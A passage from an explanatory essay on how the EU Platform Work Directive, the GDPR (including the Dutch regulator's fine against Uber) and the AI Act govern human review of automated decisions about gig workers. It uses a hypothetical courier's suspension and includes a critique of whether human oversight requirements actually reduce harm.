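On Monday 1 March a reviewer on the platform's staff reads the recommendation to suspend Sofia and agrees with it. The platform must give her written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. She can also ask for an explanation and discuss the facts with a contact person, who must have the training and authority for the job. On 10 March she requests a formal review, and the platform has until 24 March to reply in writing.

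If the suspension infringed Sofia's rights, the platform must reverse it, or offer compensation if that is impossible. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which can mean changing the software or no longer using it. The timetable is odd because the platform has to correct a decision within two weeks of adopting it. Read literally, this means by 15 March, nine days before it has to answer her request. Courts may decide that the two weeks run from the outcome of the review instead.

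The directive does not require the reviewer to talk to Sofia before suspending her. This is a serious omission. The child-protection screeners described earlier could correct bad scores partly by using information the scores lacked, but Sofia's reviewer may have only the delivery records that led to the software's error. If Sofia is an employee, her country's ordinary disciplinary rules still apply and may give her a hearing first.

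The directive also does not specify how carefully the reviewer must examine each case. It requires platforms to provide "sufficient" staff for "effective" oversight but does not quantify either term. Reviewing 200 proposed suspensions a week takes about 67 hours at 20 minutes each, or nearly two full-time jobs, while one person can finish them in a day at two minutes each.

Some self-employed people cannot use this review procedure. If a courier counts as a business offering services to consumers through the platform, a 2019 EU regulation governs the review of such decisions instead.

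### When the software harms people without breaking a rule

Now suppose nobody suspends Sofia, but the software keeps giving her the steepest routes at the end of long shifts because she is fast. Every assignment is correct by the system's objective. Under the directive's article on oversight, a platform must act if it finds a high risk of discrimination or individual decisions that have infringed someone's rights. Sofia's routes may be exhausting without meeting either condition. Her reviewer could flag them, and the platform could still leave the formula unchanged.

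The article on health and safety is more useful. Platforms must assess the risk of accidents, mental strain and physical strain, and take preventive measures. They may not use software in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers or endangers their health. A lawyer could argue that Sofia's routes breach this article and so infringe her rights, which would trigger the duty to change the software. The argument seems sound, but it depends on how courts interpret "undue pressure".

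It would also help Sofia only if she is an employee. Regulators can fine a platform up to the limit in the EU's data-protection law for breaking the rules on oversight and data, but each government sets its own penalties for breaches of the safety article.

The directive bans automated systems from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state and from inferring their state of health. A platform that wanted to protect Sofia therefore could not have its software estimate how tired or distressed she is. The ban protects couriers from intrusive monitoring, but it also rules out one way of adding the omitted harm to the system's objective. The platform could still limit hours or climbs, which it can count without estimating how she feels.

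Workers' representatives may be able to spot objective drift before it starts. If a platform plans to double the weight its software gives to lateness, it must tell them beforehand, because it has to disclose the relative importance of the main factors. Few of the reviewers in earlier sections knew that much about a coming change. The representatives can also bring in an expert, at the platform's expense if it has more than 250 workers in the country. But the platform only has to consult the representatives, who cannot block the change.

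An Italian case shows why access to the formula matters. Simet and Bacciarelli report that a court in Bologna ruled in 2020 that Deliveroo's software had unlawfully penalised couriers. The software reduced their access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. Its formula did not account for the reasons for absences, much as Amazon's ranking of pickers did not account for why a worker was slow. Checking the arithmetic in one courier's score would not have revealed this problem.

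In 2026 a court in Milan placed the Italian businesses of the delivery companies Deliveroo and Glovo under judicial supervision over labour exploitation. This is a much stronger intervention than overriding a decision because it reaches the company's management. Both cases came from outside the platforms' own oversight staff.

Workers may hide this kind of harm by adapting to the software. In Human Rights Watch's research across a dozen countries, drivers said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts. The platform's records would show the ride as accepted and completed, so a reviewer would need to ask drivers about rides they had wanted to refuse.

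### The fine against Uber

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies directly in every member state and already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million under this law. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data-protection authorities.

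Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The authority found that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters) that the suspected frauds included unnecessary detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them. A driver might make a detour to avoid a closed road, and a person who reviewed the trip could find that the detour was necessary.

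Uber disputes the findings and has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and a chance to contest suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, since it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure understates how many drivers the software affected, because it excludes the other years in the case and temporary suspensions, which even when brief mean lost income for drivers who depend on the app.

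The authority treated the decisions as automated because no human intervened, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an account by the French regulator that worked on the case. If the courts accept that finding, this case will be easier to judge than one where someone confirms 200 decisions in a morning. Sterling notes that the GDPR calls for meaningful human review, and the new directive gives courts more to examine. They can ask what training the reviewer had and whether she had the authority to refuse. They could also ask how often she refused, although a low override rate is ambiguous.

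Checking suspensions properly could matter to many people. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of all those surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. The proportion in Europe could be quite different, because the survey comes from a campaigning organisation and a place without these European rules.

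The Uber case also shows how slowly outside enforcement can work. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human-rights association, complained to the French regulator on the drivers' behalf in 2020, and the fine came six years later. By then Uber had stopped the violations, but many of the drivers had presumably found other work. A two-week review would be far more useful to a suspended driver, if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the software.

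### National laws at the deadline

No government voted against the directive in 2024, and only Germany abstained, according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026). Most governments still missed the deadline. Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) cites a count by the news site EUobserver, which found that four countries met it. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing a day before the deadline, counted three and did not include Lithuania.

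The table adds details from Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026), DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026), Kowalik's *Polska zmaga się z unijną dyrektywą o pracy platformowej* (2026), and Arthur Cox's *A Practical Roadmap For Employer Compliance With The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

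| Country | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Italy, Lithuania, Slovakia | Met the deadline | Haász |
| Cyprus, Malta | Earlier laws already give platform workers an employment status | Haász |
| Bulgaria, Sweden | Already comply with parts of the directive | Haász |
| Czechia | Complies with parts; key provisions of a draft act expected on 1 January 2027 | Haász, Szabová |
| Poland | Missed the deadline; a draft had appeared by early November | Kowalik |
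| France | Still drafting; the labour minister had said it would be late | Simet and Bacciarelli |
| Germany | Drafting by May, but no published draft by December | DLA Piper, Simet and Bacciarelli |
| Denmark | No published draft | Simet and Bacciarelli |
| Ireland | Had begun work by March | Arthur Cox |

If Sofia worked in Berlin, she could still use the GDPR and existing German employment law, but she could not yet count on the directive's two-week review. The platform's reviewers would also lack the directive's specific protection from reprisals.

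Governments that continue to delay risk fines. Simet and Bacciarelli note that the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay over a separate directive that protects whistleblowers. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

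Trade unions worry about the content of the late laws as well as the delay. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports their warning that other countries plan to weaken existing labour laws. Governments may not use the directive to justify lowering the protection workers already have, so unions would have grounds to challenge such a law. Platforms typically regard their workers as freelancers, which conflicts with the presumption of employment. Uber argues in the Dutch case that it already has human reviews and a way to contest suspensions.

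Political attention has focused largely on employment status. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an analysis of Germany's preparations, argues that the debate there has narrowed to this question, although the directive also regulates how software manages people. A government could settle who counts as an employee and copy the oversight rules without deciding how many reviewers are enough or what they must check, which would leave inspectors little to enforce.

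### The AI Act's wider reach

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems by type, whatever kind of organisation uses them. Its list of high-risk uses includes allocating tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, monitoring their performance, and setting priorities for emergency dispatch. An AI system that chose between ambulance crews A and B in an EU country could therefore fall under the Act, even though the ambulance service is not a platform.

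Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This wording is close to that of the Platform Work Directive, but the Act does not require an evaluation every two years with workers' representatives. The Act protects people who report breaches of it, but has no specific rule against punishing an overseer for overriding a system.

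The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses described here.

Neither law would necessarily help crew A's driver, because an overseer with a stop button could still see a correct decision on the screen.

### Whether oversight excuses bad software

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such rules can make matters worse. The rules ask people to catch errors that research suggests people often miss. Because a human is formally in charge, an organisation can defend a faulty system as safe and blame the overseer when it fails. Green was writing about governments, but a platform could use the same defence.

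Suppose the software proposes 200 suspensions each week and 20 are wrong. Without reviewers, the platform wrongly suspends 20 couriers. If reviewers reject 30% of the wrong proposals, that number falls to 14. This is an improvement, but the platform can now tell each of the 14 that a trained person made the decision.

The danger grows if managers trust the reviewers too much and set the software to flag more people, expecting somebody to check. If the software then proposed 400 suspensions, 80 of them wrong, reviewers with the same success rate would prevent 24 of the wrongful suspensions. The platform would still wrongly suspend 56 couriers, nearly three times as many as when it had no reviewers.

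Defenders of the directive can answer that it does not rely on reviewers alone. Sofia gets written reasons and a second review, workers' representatives see the factors behind decisions, and a platform that finds a decision infringed a worker's rights must prevent similar decisions. Some of the 14 couriers would presumably win their reviews. Removing the human decision would also bring back what the Dutch authority punished Uber for, and it would not improve the software.

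This reply is persuasive about the directive as a whole, but it does not resolve the problem with the oversight duty. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The directive requires competent reviewers but does not require platforms to measure what those reviewers catch. A national regulator could partly fill this gap by treating oversight as "effective" only if the platform tests it, for instance with planted cases.

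The directive's evaluations could also be slow to detect harm, because they are required only every two years. Software making 300,000 assignments a day would make about 219 million in that time. The random sampling described earlier could reveal a doubled rate of harm within weeks. A platform could check more often, such as every month, but the directive does not require it to.

### What would show an effect

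There is no direct evidence yet that the directive has reduced harm, since its deadline passed only days ago. Uber stopped the practices that the authority objected to, but the public summaries of the Uber case do not report whether the company now wrongly suspends fewer drivers.

Researchers could study the effect of the national laws by comparing changes in wrongful suspensions in Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia with changes in countries that are late in passing theirs. They would need figures from before December 2026, and they would have to allow for differences between the countries' courts and labour markets. On its own, a fall in successful appeals could mean either that there were fewer wrongful suspensions or that more couriers had given up on appealing.

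Platforms must regularly tell authorities how many people work for them and, on request, provide average hours and income. The directive does not require statistics on suspensions, overrides or reversals. The Commission must review the directive by December 2029, with particular attention to subcontractors and the presumption of employment, but it is not specifically required to examine whether reviewers catch harmful decisions. Governments may add stronger protections, so those still drafting their laws could require platforms to publish how many suspensions the software proposed, how many a reviewer rejected and how many the platform later reversed.
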